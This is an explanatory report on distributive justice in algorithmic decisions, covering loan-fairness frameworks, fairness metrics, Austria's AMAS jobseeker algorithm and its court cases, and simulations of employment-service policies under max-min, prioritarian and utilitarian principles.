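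When a decision affects many people, as in kidney allocation, someone has to combine their preferences. A chatbot can often avoid this by finding out what each user wants. *When to Ask a Question* models a user who has n preferences about an answer and gets one unit of utility for each that the assistant satisfies without asking. Suppose there are ten preferences, and 95% of users want one version of all ten while 5% want the opposite. An assistant that guesses the majority's version gives the majority 10 units and the minority 0, an average of 9.5. If it asks about one preference first, it can infer the other nine, and everyone gets 9. A utilitarian assistant would therefore guess, while a max-min assistant would ask.

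## Loan decisions judged as an institution would be

A bank learns little by asking loan applicants what they want, since nearly all of them want the loan, so it has to decide in advance which kinds of applicant will get one. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, argue that the algorithm behind such decisions plays a role like that of a social institution in a theory of justice. Whatever the bank's goal, its rule distributes benefits and harms across groups of people, and theories of justice are about how institutions should do that.

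Most researchers in the previous sections picked one principle and built it into training. Hertweck and colleagues start from a model that already predicts who will repay, and leave the choice of principle to the bank and its applicants. Their framework lists six questions that somebody has to answer, openly or not, before anyone can call a decision rule fair.

### Where the analogy comes from

Hertweck and colleagues take the analogy from a 2019 paper by Heidari, Loi, Gummadi and Krause, which linked fairness metrics to theories of equality of opportunity. In Rawls's version, people with the same native talent and willingness to use it should have the same chance of a good position. John Roemer's version accepts inequalities that come from people's choices but not from their circumstances. Heidari and co-authors subtract what a person has earned through effort from what the person actually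 gets, and ask whether the remainder is fairly distributed.

A fairness metric then implies a view about effort. A bank that attributes repayment to effort might compare only the men and women who would repay, while a bank that attributes it to circumstances would compare all men with all women. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) summarises the 2019 paper as treating equal acceptance rates, equal error rates, equal accuracy and equal predictive value as different versions of equality of opportunity.

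All of these metrics require something to be equal. Heidari and co-authors mention max-min only briefly, as an alternative that avoids levelling down. Hertweck and colleagues make the choice between equality and its alternatives a separate question. Their analogy requires only that a bank's software settle what people of each description will receive, not that it belong to Rawls's basic structure.

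### Six questions for a bank

Hertweck and colleagues illustrate the questions with a simplified case study that uses made-up benefit numbers. They propose that, in practice, experts and representatives of the applicants choose these numbers.

| Question | Answer in the case study |
|---|---|
| What does the decision maker gain or lose? | 10% interest on a repaid loan, or the whole loan on a default |
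| What do the people affected gain or lose? | +10 for a loan they repay, −5 for a default, −1 if refused a loan they would have repaid, 0 if refused one they would not |
| Which groups should we compare? | Women and men |
| Who has an equal claim to benefit? | Everyone who would repay |
| Which pattern of distribution is just? | Max-min |
| How much fairness should give way to the decision maker's interest? | Left to negotiation |

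For the third question, group membership must be a plausible cause, direct or indirect, of unequal predictions or outcomes. Women and men meet this condition in a sexist society. The condition makes it harder for a bank to redraw the groups until their averages match.

The fourth question is what counts as a "claim differentiator", a feature such as need, effort or contribution that gives some people a stronger claim than others. Equal claims don't necessarily require equal outcomes. Someone may think all reliable borrowers have the same claim but still prefer an unequal outcome to an equal one in which they all do worse.

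The bank and its applicants already have conflicting interests under the first two answers. If, for simplicity, every refusal counts as 0, an applicant who repays with probability p gains 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 from a loan on average, which is positive when p exceeds one third. (If a wrongly refused applicant counts as −1, the threshold is 31%.) On a loan of 100, the bank expects to gain 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100, which is positive only when p exceeds 91%. The dispute about fairness is mostly about applicants with p between one third and 91%, for whom a loan is good for the applicant but bad for the bank.

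### Four patterns and two groups

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper by four of the same authors, gives a formula for each pattern. Let E be a group's average expected gain from the decisions, counting only people with the same claim.

- Equality: E is the same in both groups.
- Max-min: the rule makes the lower E as high as possible.
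- Prioritarianism: the rule maximises k × (the lower E) + (the higher E), with k above 1.
- Sufficiency: E reaches a threshold t in every group.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups ask for a loan of 100, and all have an equal claim. In group A, 60 applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and 40 have an 85% chance. In group B, 30 have a 95% chance, 20 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 20% chance. Those last 50 would each lose 2 units on average from a loan, so no rule in the table lends to them.

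| Rule | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Average gain in A | Average gain in B | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 91% | 91% | 5.55 | 2.78 | 405 |
| Lenient to A | 80% | 91% | 8.65 | 2.78 | 145 |
| Lenient to B | 91% | 70% | 5.55 | 4.03 | 55 |
| Lenient to both | 80% | 70% | 8.65 | 4.03 | −205 |
| No loans | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the bank's money didn't matter, max-min and prioritarianism would hardly differ. Being lenient to both groups would be best under prioritarianism for any k, and tied for best under max-min. The two principles differ because a bank that has to break even can be lenient to only one group.

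Max-min selects the rule lenient to B. Prioritarianism ranks the rule lenient to A highest if k is 2, by 14.2 to 13.6, and the rule lenient to B highest if k is 3, by 17.6 to 17.0, with the switch just below 2.5. Strict equality allows only the last rule, under which nobody gets a loan. A bank with finer scores could also reach equality by lending to only 30 of A's 60 safest applicants. The first three rules meet a sufficiency threshold of 2.5. At a threshold of 4, the rule lenient to B is the only one the bank can afford that passes, and at 5 no affordable rule does.

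The prioritarian formula differs slightly from Parfit's view, in which a person's weight depends on how well off they are in absolute terms. The formula gives the weight k to whichever group is lower, even if both are doing well. This resembles the generalised Gini function, which weights people by rank. Because the formula adds up group averages, a group of ten applicants counts as much as a group of ten thousand. It has one practical advantage over a sum of square roots: adding the same constant to all the benefits never changes which rule scores highest.

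### Standard metrics as special cases

Baumann and colleagues show that the usual fairness metrics are what remains when the pattern is equality and the other answers take particular values.

| Metric that must be equal | What counts as a benefit | Who has an equal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Getting a loan | Everyone |
| True positive rate | Getting a loan | People who would repay |
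| False positive rate | Getting a loan | People who would default |
| Positive predictive value | Repaying | People who get a loan |

With acceptance rates, for example, the benefit is 1 for any loan and 0 for any refusal, so E is the share of the group that gets a loan. Any other two values would work, as long as they differ and are the same for both groups. A bank that equalises acceptance rates therefore assumes that a loan is worth as much to someone who will default as to someone who will repay it.

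In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica compared defendants who behaved alike, while the tool's supporters compared defendants whom the tool had scored alike, so the two sides answered the fourth question differently. The supporters' answer is harder to justify morally because it bases people's claims on the tool's own predictions about them.

Baumann and colleagues use a medical example to show what a metric can miss when it counts decisions rather than their effects. A cancer drug cures everyone who takes it but gives some patients severe side effects. They measure harm in lost years of healthy life: 0 for a cure without side effects, 0.4 for no treatment and 0.8 for a cure with side effects. Treatment therefore reduces expected harm only for patients with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital already treats those patients. Minority patients are less likely to avoid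 side effects, so a smaller share of them get the drug. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients who can expect to be worse off with the drug, withhold it from majority patients who can expect to benefit, or both. Applying max-min to the expected effects would not change the hospital's rule.

### Rival principles on one parole tool

Before this framework existed, Leben (2020) compared principles in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* by applying them to an invented parole tool. The tool rates 300 of 600 white prisoners and 100 of 200 Black prisoners as high-risk. Of those rated high-risk, 270 white and 90 Black prisoners would reoffend. Of those rated low-risk, 20 white and 50 Black prisoners would reoffend.

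| Principle | What should match | White prisoners | Black prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality in what the designers intend | High-risk ratings that are correct | 90% | 90% |
| Equality for the people harmed | Peaceful prisoners rated high-risk | 10% | 17% |
| Desert | Dangerous prisoners rated high-risk | 93% | 64% |

The tool passes the first test and fails the other two. For principles based on consequences, Leben assigns a utility to each outcome. Detention has a utility of -100 for a dangerous prisoner and -200 for a peaceful one, while release has a utility of 100 for either. For the public, detaining a dangerous prisoner has a utility of 400, and releasing one has a utility of -400. Leben also suggests multiplying the figures for peaceful Black prisoners by 1.4, because jailing them perpetuates a history of deprivation.

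Utilitarians add these figures up. Leben's other rule, which he calls prioritarian although it is max-min, raises the lowest figure among the outcome categories. Leben does not calculate what this rule would choose, but the lowest figure is −300 each, for the 50 dangerous Black prisoners whom the tool would release. Raising that figure means releasing fewer of them, so the rule would keep more Black prisoners in prison even though it is meant to protect the worst-off.

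This happens because the −300 combines a gain of 100 for the prisoner with a loss of 400 for the public. The prisoners in the "worst-off" category are free and better off than those in detention. If only the prisoners' own gains and losses count, the average is −5 in both groups, so neither group counts as worse off under max-min. Hertweck and colleagues avoid the confusion by asking separate questions about the decision maker and the people affected.

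### What the credit case study measured

For their case study, Hertweck and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a public dataset of German borrowers and tried about 40,000 decision rules. Each rule set one threshold for women and one for men, and could accept either the people above a threshold or those below it. They scored every rule on the bank's average profit and on the lower of the two groups' average gains.

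Most of these rules are not worth using, because another rule is at least as good on both fairness and profit and better on one. The rest form the Pareto front, where increasing fairness always lowers profit. In the two-group example under max-min, the strict rule and the rule that is lenient to B are on the front, but the rule that is lenient to A is not, because the strict rule has the same lowest average and a higher profit.

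In the German data, the most profitable rule left women with the lower average gain. The front had 35 marked rules, and most of the fairer ones would have lost the bank money. Hertweck and colleagues favoured a few of the profitable rules, at the point where earning slightly more would mean giving up a lot of fairness. They concede that no theory guides this last choice.

Only people who would repay have a claim, so the fairness score leaves out the −5 for a default. These people gain 10 if they get a loan and lose 1 if they don't, which makes a group's average 11 times its true positive rate, minus 1. The fairest rule by this score gives a loan to everyone who would repay. Lending to every applicant would do that, even though the loan would ruin some of them, and the bank's wish to avoid losses is the only reason not to. Despite its questions about benefit, the case study ends up with minimax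 error on false negatives, one of the objectives from the section on group error.

The answer to the fourth question can also change which group is worse off, even though nothing changes for any applicant. When everyone has a claim, group B is worse off under the rule that is lenient to B, with 4.03 against 5.55 for group A. If only people who would repay have a claim, A is worse off under the same rule, because it gives loans to 63% of them in A and 81% in B.

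The sixth question fits the analogy with institutions least well. A Rawlsian institution has no profit to weigh against justice, and under the difference principle the bank's profit would count only because the bank must stay solvent to lend. A bank that took the analogy seriously would choose the point on the front where it makes just enough profit to stay in business, which in the two-group example means being lenient to B and making a profit of 55. Hertweck and colleagues ask for less than that, which is probably why a bank might consider their proposal.

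### Rules that turn away the safest applicants

Hertweck and colleagues assumed that the best rules would be threshold rules but did not prove it for max-min. Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that every rule on the Pareto front applies a single threshold to each group's predicted probabilities, whether the fairness score is based on equality, max-min or prioritarianism. This holds for any method of training, so no system using the same information can beat the front. The proof covers one fairness score at a time and lets the thresholds differ between groups.

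Some of the optimal thresholds accept people with a lower chance of success and refuse those with a higher one. This can happen when a positive decision helps some people and hurts others, as a loan does. In one example, the decision maker gains 1 unit from a correct acceptance and loses 0.5 from a wrong one, while the person accepted gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second. The fairness score is the gap between the two groups' average gains.

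One way to narrow that gap is to lower the better-off group's average. At first, the decision maker loses less by accepting more people who will probably fail than by refusing people who will probably succeed. When a person who is certain to fail is accepted, the decision maker loses 0.5 and the group loses 1. Once the whole group is accepted, only refusals can lower its average further. Refusing a person who is certain to succeed takes 1 from both the decision maker and the group. Refusing a person with a 60% chance of success takes 0.4 from the decision maker but only 0.2 from the group, which is twice the loss to the decision maker for each unit taken from the group. The decision maker therefore loses least by refusing the people most likely to succeed. In the example, the front consists of rules that do this once the gap has to be smaller than 0.18.

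In the loan example, max-min gives no reason to turn away a group's safest borrowers, because doing so lowers both the group's average and the bank's profit without raising any other group's average. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, likewise reports cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

Many people object to different thresholds for different groups, and the law may forbid them. Leaving group membership out of the data may not prevent them. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm that looked for good trade-offs on the Adult income data without access to the protected attribute. When it had to reduce the gap in acceptance rates, it still ended up with a blurred threshold for each group, apparently because other features revealed group membership. They also show that an auditor can locate the front using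 only the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group, which is much easier to estimate than each applicant's own probability. A court could then ask whether a lender could have been fairer at the same profit.

### Gains from a loan and overall levels

Hertweck and colleagues count only what people gain or lose through the decision, not how well off they are otherwise. Rawls, by contrast, considers people's lifetime prospects, and Parfit considers how well off they are in absolute terms. In Kuppler and colleagues' version of the priority rule, the moral value of giving someone a resource depends on how much that person already has.

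Max-min can select leniency toward different groups depending on whether it is applied to gains or to overall levels. Suppose the people in group A are poor but careful with money and start at 10 on the same scale, while those in group B are comfortable and start at 40. The rule that is lenient to B, which max-min selected on gains alone, takes A to 15.55 and B to 44.03. The rule that is lenient to A takes A to 18.65 and B to 42.78. On overall levels, max-min selects leniency to A, because A is far below B under both rules.

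The group with less to gain from a lender is often also the poorer one, and then the two approaches agree. But this depends on the facts about borrowers, and the framework doesn't include a check for it. Its third question covers whether groups have unjustly unequal chances in life, but not which group has the worse chances.

Hertweck and colleagues allow for a loan being worth more to members of a marginalised group, but recording this would work against that group under max-min on gains. If a loan were worth twice as much to the poorer group, that group's average gain would double, so it would appear less badly off and could lose its priority to the richer group.

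Knowing people's overall levels would also help in choosing k. The framework doesn't specify whether k should be 2 or 3, although in the example this choice decides which group gets the extra loans. If a prioritarian knows that A starts at 10 and B at 40, and values levels by their square roots, a small benefit to someone in A counts √(40/10) = 2 times as much as the same benefit to someone in B. With the exponent −3 from the report's first table, it counts 256 times as much. The bank would still have to choose an exponent, but it could use the same one for all its decisions, and the extra weight would go to the people who are actually poor.

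Counting only gains places a reasonable limit on a bank's responsibility. A bank knows little about its customers' lives and did not cause most of the inequality between them, and few people would want it to estimate how well each applicant's life is going. But max-min on gains prioritizes the people who get least from the bank, who may not be the people who are worst off.

Kuppler and colleagues blame much of the confusion on a failure to separate prediction from decision. They found only two links between the standard metrics and theories of justice, both weak. Error metrics apply equality of opportunity to the distribution of mistakes, and acceptance-rate metrics express a form of luck egalitarianism, which seeks to correct inequalities due to bad luck. None of the metrics captured desert, sufficiency or priority. They think a model should describe the world, including its injustices,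 as accurately as possible, and the decision rule should then correct those injustices. If discrimination makes it harder for women to find work, people using a model that hides this difference won't see that women need more help.

On this point the framework does what Kuppler and colleagues ask, since it takes the predictions as given and applies the principle to the decision rule. For the predictions themselves, they want everyone to face the same chance of error. This is strict equality, which is open to the levelling-down objection they describe in the same paper.

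### Averages and the worst-off 5%

Minimax group error can overlook badly-off members of a group that does well on average. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) extend this objection to every form of max-min that compares group averages.

They propose separating two tests that earlier work, including their own, had treated as one. Most theories of justice describe an ideal distribution between individuals, which no real system achieves. The first test is therefore how far the results fall short for individuals. The second is whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others, which they think fairness metrics are meant to measure. A distribution that comes close enough to the ideal on the first test is "approximately just", but it can still fail the second, for instance if the few people for whom it falls short all belong to one group.

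For max-min, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi first measure the average for the worst-off 5% of individuals, since the single worst-off person may be an outlier. They then test whether members of every group are equally likely to be in that 5%, or whether the worst-off 5% of each group do equally well. They imagine six workers with hourly wages from €10 to €60. In one distribution the wages alternate between two groups, and in the other one group gets the three lowest wages. Max-min and leximin rank the two distributions equally, but Hertweck, Heitz and Loi think a supporter of max-min should prefer the first if the groups are equally talented and motivated.

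The second test requires equality, so a bank could pass it by making better-off groups worse off (levelling down). Hertweck, Heitz and Loi recognise this and suggest a minimum level for every group instead, which again requires a threshold. The two tests can also conflict. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi note that Rawls would give priority to the second test, because fair equality of opportunity comes before the difference principle, but they leave open which test should take priority in general.

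Under the first test, max-min for the worst-off 5%, the bank in the loan example should stop lending, which is an unwelcome result. The worst-off 5% are 10 of the 200 applicants. Under the strict rule, 4 or 5 of the 90 borrowers will default and lose 5 units each, so the average for the worst-off ten is about −2.3. Leniency to B raises the number of defaults to 9 or 10 and lowers the average to about −4.8. If the bank lends to nobody, the average is 0, the highest of the three.

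Using expected gains instead of actual outcomes doesn't help. The worst-off ten are then people the bank refuses, whose gain is 0 under every rule in the table, so the rules tie. Group averages avoid both results, but they let one borrower's gain offset another's default.

If the bank counted applicants' overall well-being, the worst-off 5% would no longer consist mainly of defaulters, because a comfortable borrower who defaults may still be better off than a poor applicant whom the bank refuses. A loan to a poor person who will probably repay could then raise the average among the worst-off 5%. But to apply max-min this way, the bank would need to know how well off its applicants are in the rest of their lives.

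## Employment services that predict who will stay out of work

An employment service has records of its clients' work, training and health, so it knows more about their lives than a bank knows about its applicants'. It also meets many of them when they are badly off. It is usually a public body, and a jobseeker who can't get a training course there has no competing office to try. So its rules for distributing help fit Rawls's idea of an institution better than a private lender's rules do.

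### Austria's three groups

In 2016 the AMS, Austria's public employment service, began developing AMAS, a program to estimate jobseekers' prospects. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, AMAS calculated the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It used age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, earlier career, the regional labour market and the time since registration. It did not use motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

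AMAS then sorted people into three groups: those with good prospects in the next six months, those with poor prospects over the next two years, and a middle group of everyone else (Zezulka and Genin, 2024, *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*). The AMS planned to concentrate its support on the middle group. Supporters of the plan argued that courses are expensive and make little difference to people who will find work anyway or who are very unlikely to find it. According to the trade news site PPC Land, people in the group with poor prospects would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training.

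This argument concerns how much people gain from help, but AMAS predicted how likely they were to find work. Suppose the service has one place on a course and three jobseekers who want it.

| Jobseeker's prospects | Chance of work within a year, without the course | With the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85% | 88% | 3 points |
| Middle | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Low | 20% | 26% | 6 points |

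The person with low prospects is at the highest risk of staying out of work, but the person with middling prospects gains the most from a place. A utilitarian gives the place to the person with middling prospects, as the AMS would have done. If we measure how well off people are by their chance of work, then under max-min the place goes to the person with low prospects, even if it raises their chance by only a tenth of a percentage point.

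The prioritarian answer depends on the weights. The course raises the middle and low chances by the same proportion, 30%, so the two people have equal claims to the place under the logarithm, which corresponds to an exponent of 0 in the power family. The place goes to the person with the middle chance if the exponent is higher, such as the square root's 0.5, and to the person with the low chance if it is lower.

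A mild prioritarian could therefore have accepted the Austrian plan if the gains were as its supporters assumed. If the person in the low group gained nothing, even leximin would give the place to the person in the middle group. But Zezulka and Genin found no serious argument that predictions of unemployment can replace estimates of how well help works. They suspect that some people seemed beyond help because people like them had received ineffective programmes in the past.

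Some research assumes that the people at highest risk gain at least as much from help as anyone else. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) scores welfare from 0 to 1 and assumes that aid raises everyone's score by the same amount, up to the maximum of 1. If aid adds 0.2, a person at 0.3 gains 0.2 and a person at 0.95 gains only 0.05, so helping the worst-off first also maximises total welfare. This assumption is reasonable for cash up to a fixed standard of living, but much less obvious for a computer course, which may be most useful to people who already have some of the skills it builds on.

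A person's chance of finding work is also a narrow measure of how well off they are. Someone near retirement with savings may have poor job prospects without being among the least advantaged in Rawls's sense.

### What the courts decided

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021, when the AMS had planned to make advisers use it. The authority held that the law governing the employment service did not authorise this kind of profiling, and that advisers might adopt the results without further thought. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, reasoning that advisers made the final decision.

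The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment in December 2023. Earlier that month, the European Court of Justice had held in a case about credit scores that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else's decision depends heavily on it. EU law prohibits such decisions when they significantly affect people, with a few exceptions that require safeguards. The Austrian judges reasoned that AMAS might still determine people's groups even if advisers had learned to question it. They sent the case back because the lower court had not established how advisers were to use the score. In the same ruling, they found the statute clear enough about which data the AMS may process and for what purpose, according to an excerpt on gesetzefinden.at.

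On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban again. It found that advisers interviewed each client before assessing their prospects and had real power to overrule the program, which could not overwrite their corrections. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still file an extraordinary appeal.

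The ruling came too late for AMAS. The ban had also covered storing the data, so the AMS had already deleted everything in 2020 and lost most of the roughly €2.5 million invested. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said the service would not revive the project.

The dispute was about legal authority and the role of advisers, so none of these rulings settled whether the middle group had the strongest claim to help. A program that prioritized the low group would have raised the same legal questions.

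### Swiss jobseekers under two policies

Zezulka and Genin tested the Austrian idea on Swiss data. They object that most fairness research checks the distribution of predictions before anyone uses them. They think the distribution of unemployment afterwards is what matters, and that depends on what the service does with the predictions. A "dove" policy gives courses to the people at highest risk and a "hawk" policy withholds courses from them, so the same prediction error can help a person under one policy and hurt them under the other.

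A forecast of a new policy's effect combines outcome rates observed under the old policy with the new policy's assignment of people to courses. Suppose that among women with a certain work history, 50% become long-term unemployed without a course and 40% with one. If the new policy raises the share who take the course from 10% to 30%, the expected rate of long-term unemployment for these women falls from 49% to 47%. The forecast for all women is the average of these rates over all work histories, weighted by how common each history is among women.

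The method requires data on everything that influenced both the caseworkers' choices and the outcomes, and it requires programmes to keep working as well as before. It also can't assess a programme for a given type of person if nobody of that type has ever attended it.

The data describe people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in 2003. Zezulka and Genin used 64,296 of them, all from German-speaking cantons, and simulated the policies on half. They counted a person as long-term unemployed if he or she stayed out of work for 12 months after starting a programme. Vocational training and computer courses each reduced this risk by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses by about 5. Employment programmes and job search programmes, which were the most common kind, increased it by 2 to 3 points.

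The simulation then ranked jobseekers by predicted risk. A policy modelled on the employment service in Flanders, Belgium, served those at highest risk first. The Austrian-style policy served people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk first and everyone else afterwards in random order. In the results below, each person got the programme that worked best for them among those with places left.

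| Who comes first | Number of places | Long-term unemployed, women | Long-term unemployed, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual assignments, 2003 | Actual | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Highest risk | Actual | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Highest risk, with "fair" scores | Actual | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Highest risk | Five times as many | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Highest risk, with "fair" scores | Five times as many | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |
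| Middle risk | Five times as many | 35.3% | 34.1% | 1.2 points |

The "fair" scores came from a model trained to give women and men more nearly equal true positive rates. This rate is the share the model had flagged among people who stayed unemployed. The unconstrained model gave women higher risk scores, and women did stay unemployed more often. The fair model lowered women's predicted risk, which moved them down the list for the courses that worked. This isn't levelling down, because men gained from the change, but men were already better off. A max-min rule that compares the two groups by long-term unemployment therefore selects the unconstrained scores.

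Putting the middle group first was no more efficient than putting those at highest risk first. Both policies brought overall long-term unemployment to 38.6% at actual capacity and to 34.6% with five times as many places. The gap between women and men was slightly smaller when those at highest risk came first. That policy particularly helped married non-citizens, who tend to have the worst outcomes.

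These results undermine the main argument for the Austrian plan, though they don't refute it for Austria. The data are Swiss and date from 2003. The simulation also picked its middle group by rank, whereas AMAS used fixed criteria for people's prospects. The forecasts for a fivefold expansion are the least certain. If a course works partly by putting its graduates ahead of other applicants for the same jobs, it will help each person less as more people take it.

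Which programme people received mattered more than their order on the list. Giving each person the most effective available programme, instead of a random one, lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points at actual capacity and 3.7 points at five times that capacity. Assigning programmes this way requires estimates of how much each would help, which a risk score doesn't provide.

### Better predictions or more caseworkers

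Some employment services want to find the people at highest risk of staying out of work, whatever the average effect of helping them. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask whether such a service should spend its money on better predictions or on the capacity to see more people.

In their model, the service wants to find the worst-off share β of the population and can screen a share α, starting with the people whose predicted outcomes are worst. The value of the system is

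V = P(a person is screened | the person is among the worst-off β).

They assume that outcomes and prediction errors both follow a normal distribution. R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, is then enough to describe the quality of the predictions, and V depends only on α, β and R².

Take a service that wants to find the worst-off 15% and has R² = 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

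| Capacity | R² | Share of the worst-off 15% found |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | 32% |
| 25% | 0.15 | 47% |
| 15% | 0.25 | 38% |

Adding ten percentage points of capacity raises the share found by 15 points, and raising R² by 0.1 raises it by 6. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the ratio of the first gain to the second the prediction-access ratio. Here it is about 2.3, so the service should expand capacity unless doing so costs more than 2.3 times as much as improving prediction.

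For small improvements of equal size, this ratio is provably at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and capacity is no larger than the target group. The ratio becomes very large when capacity is very small.

Improving prediction helps more than expanding capacity when predictions have either no power or almost perfect accuracy. A service that screens 15% of people at random finds 15% of the worst-off. Raising R² from 0 to 0.1 increases that share to 28%, while expanding capacity by ten percentage points would increase it only to 25%. Better prediction also helps a great deal when prediction is already almost perfect and capacity exactly matches the size of the target group, because nearly every remaining miss is then a prediction error, but few public services are in that position.

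Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues checked the theory against German administrative records of 553,980 periods of unemployment among 274,515 people. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on those who became unemployed in 2015. It had an R² of 0.15. About 15% of the cases lasted over a year, which Germany defines as long-term unemployment. Screening 10% of jobseekers found 28% of these long-term cases, and screening 25% found 56%. Finding three quarters of them would require screening about 40%.

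They also tested a four-level decision tree, which fits on one sheet of paper. Its value V was 1% to 8% lower than the complex model's, depending on capacity. An office could make up for that by seeing somewhat more people, and caseworkers could explain the rule to their clients.

This measure gives priority to a worst-off group, but it isn't max-min, because missing the person who will be unemployed longest counts the same as missing someone who only just belongs to the target group. Benefits to anyone above the cutoff don't count, and the measure covers only whether people are found, not whether they are then helped. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues have in mind services that already know how to help the people they find. In the Swiss data, a service that found the right person and sent them on a typical job search programme would probably have made things worse.

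### Giving weight to the lowest outcomes

Zezulka and Genin conclude that risk scores increasingly look unnecessary, because a service could search directly for the assignment rule that produces the best distribution of outcomes. Economists call this policy learning. They use data from an experiment, or from records in which assignment was close to random, to find the rule with the highest estimated welfare.

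In most of this literature, welfare is the average outcome. *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (2019), by Toru Kitagawa and Aleksey Tetenov, instead uses a rank-dependent welfare function, W = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ, where outcomes after the programme are ordered from lowest (y₁) to highest (yₙ). Like Siddique and colleagues' generalised Gini function, it gives smaller weights to higher outcomes. One common choice of weights makes W equal to the average outcome multiplied by 1 − G. G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

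For the three jobseekers above, those weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Giving the course to the middle person produces chances of 20%, 65% and 85%, for a weighted score of 42.2. Giving it to the person with the lowest chance produces 26%, 50% and 85%, for a score of 40.6, so the middle person still gets the place. With steeper weights of 19/27, 7/27 and 1/27, the person with the lowest chance gets it, by 34.4 to 34.1. Choosing how fast the weights fall is the same kind of moral choice as choosing the exponent in the prioritarian formula.

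*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) uses a simpler criterion, the average outcome among the worst-off share α of the population. This is the plain average when α is 100%, and it approaches max-min as α shrinks. With three people, averaging over the worst-off third favours the low person, by 26 to 20, and averaging over the worst-off two thirds favours the middle person, by 42.5 to 38. The criterion is a rank-dependent function with equal weights up to a cutoff and no weight above it. It also equals the lowest average obtainable by reweighting people without raising anyone's weight by more than a factor of 1/α, which makes it close to the robust training that Hashimoto and colleagues used for speech and text.

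The worst-off share here means the people with the lowest outcomes under the policy, who may differ from those who were worst off before it. If a course could raise the low person's chance from 20% to 60%, the average for the worst-off third would rise only to 50%, because the middle person, at 50%, would now be at the bottom. This criterion would give no weight to the low person's gain from 50% to 60%, although a prioritarian would value it.

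Neither method adds anything when the outcome is a simple yes or no, such as whether a person finds work. All rank-dependent functions with positive weights then give a higher score to the policy under which more people find work, as the plain average does. If 40% stay unemployed under every policy considered, the worst-off quarter consists entirely of unemployed people under each one, so the policies tie. A service has to use a finer measure, such as income, months without work or each person's predicted chance of finding a job. However, a model with few inputs predicts similar chances for many people, which makes the distribution look more equal than it is.

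*Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026) uses Medicare records for over two million people to decide which American power plants should get equipment that removes sulphur dioxide. The method first discards any policy that could be changed to benefit one group of communities without harming another. From the rest, it picks the policy within a budget that gives poorer and richer communities the most equal health benefits. This order prevents levelling down, but the method still aims for a smaller gap, so it may pass over a policy that does more for the poorer communities.

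The word "minimax" is also common in policy learning, where its meaning is unrelated to the worst-off. *Producing Policy Recommendations* describes a standard approach that minimises the largest expected welfare loss across all states of the world that the researcher can't rule out. This approach is cautious about uncertain evidence, but a researcher can use it while maximising average income and ignoring how that income is distributed. This is one more reason to keep Rawls's distinction between a rule of choice and a principle of justice.

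### Dividing fairness from justice

The Swiss results fit a proposal by Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022) in *From fair predictions to just decisions*. They had already argued for separating prediction from decision. In this paper, they judge the prediction algorithm by its fairness and the rule that allocates the good by its justice, so a bank can meet either standard without meeting the other.

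Kuppler and colleagues regard decisions like these as matters of "local justice", the philosopher Jon Elster's term for how hospitals, universities and other organisations share out particular goods. They find that Rawls's theory gives little guidance on concrete allocations because it concerns the basic structure of society, though Iason Gabriel thinks some AI systems belong to that structure. They offer four principles of smaller scope: equality, desert, need and efficiency. They don't say which is right, since they expect an institution, its clients and the public to bargain over that.

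Need corresponds to risk, and efficiency to gain. In one example, three candidates would gain 2, 3 and 4 units from a good, but there is only enough for two. The reported inequality figures fit starting levels of 2, 4 and 1.

| Candidate | Starting level | Gain | Increase in the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.65 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 1.24 |

The efficiency principle selects B and C, who gain the most, while the need principle selects A and C, who start lowest. Kuppler and colleagues base the need principle on Parfit's priority view, but their principle ignores the size of the benefit, so it would give the good even to someone who gained nothing from it. By the sum of square roots, which does count the size of the benefit, B has a stronger claim than A.

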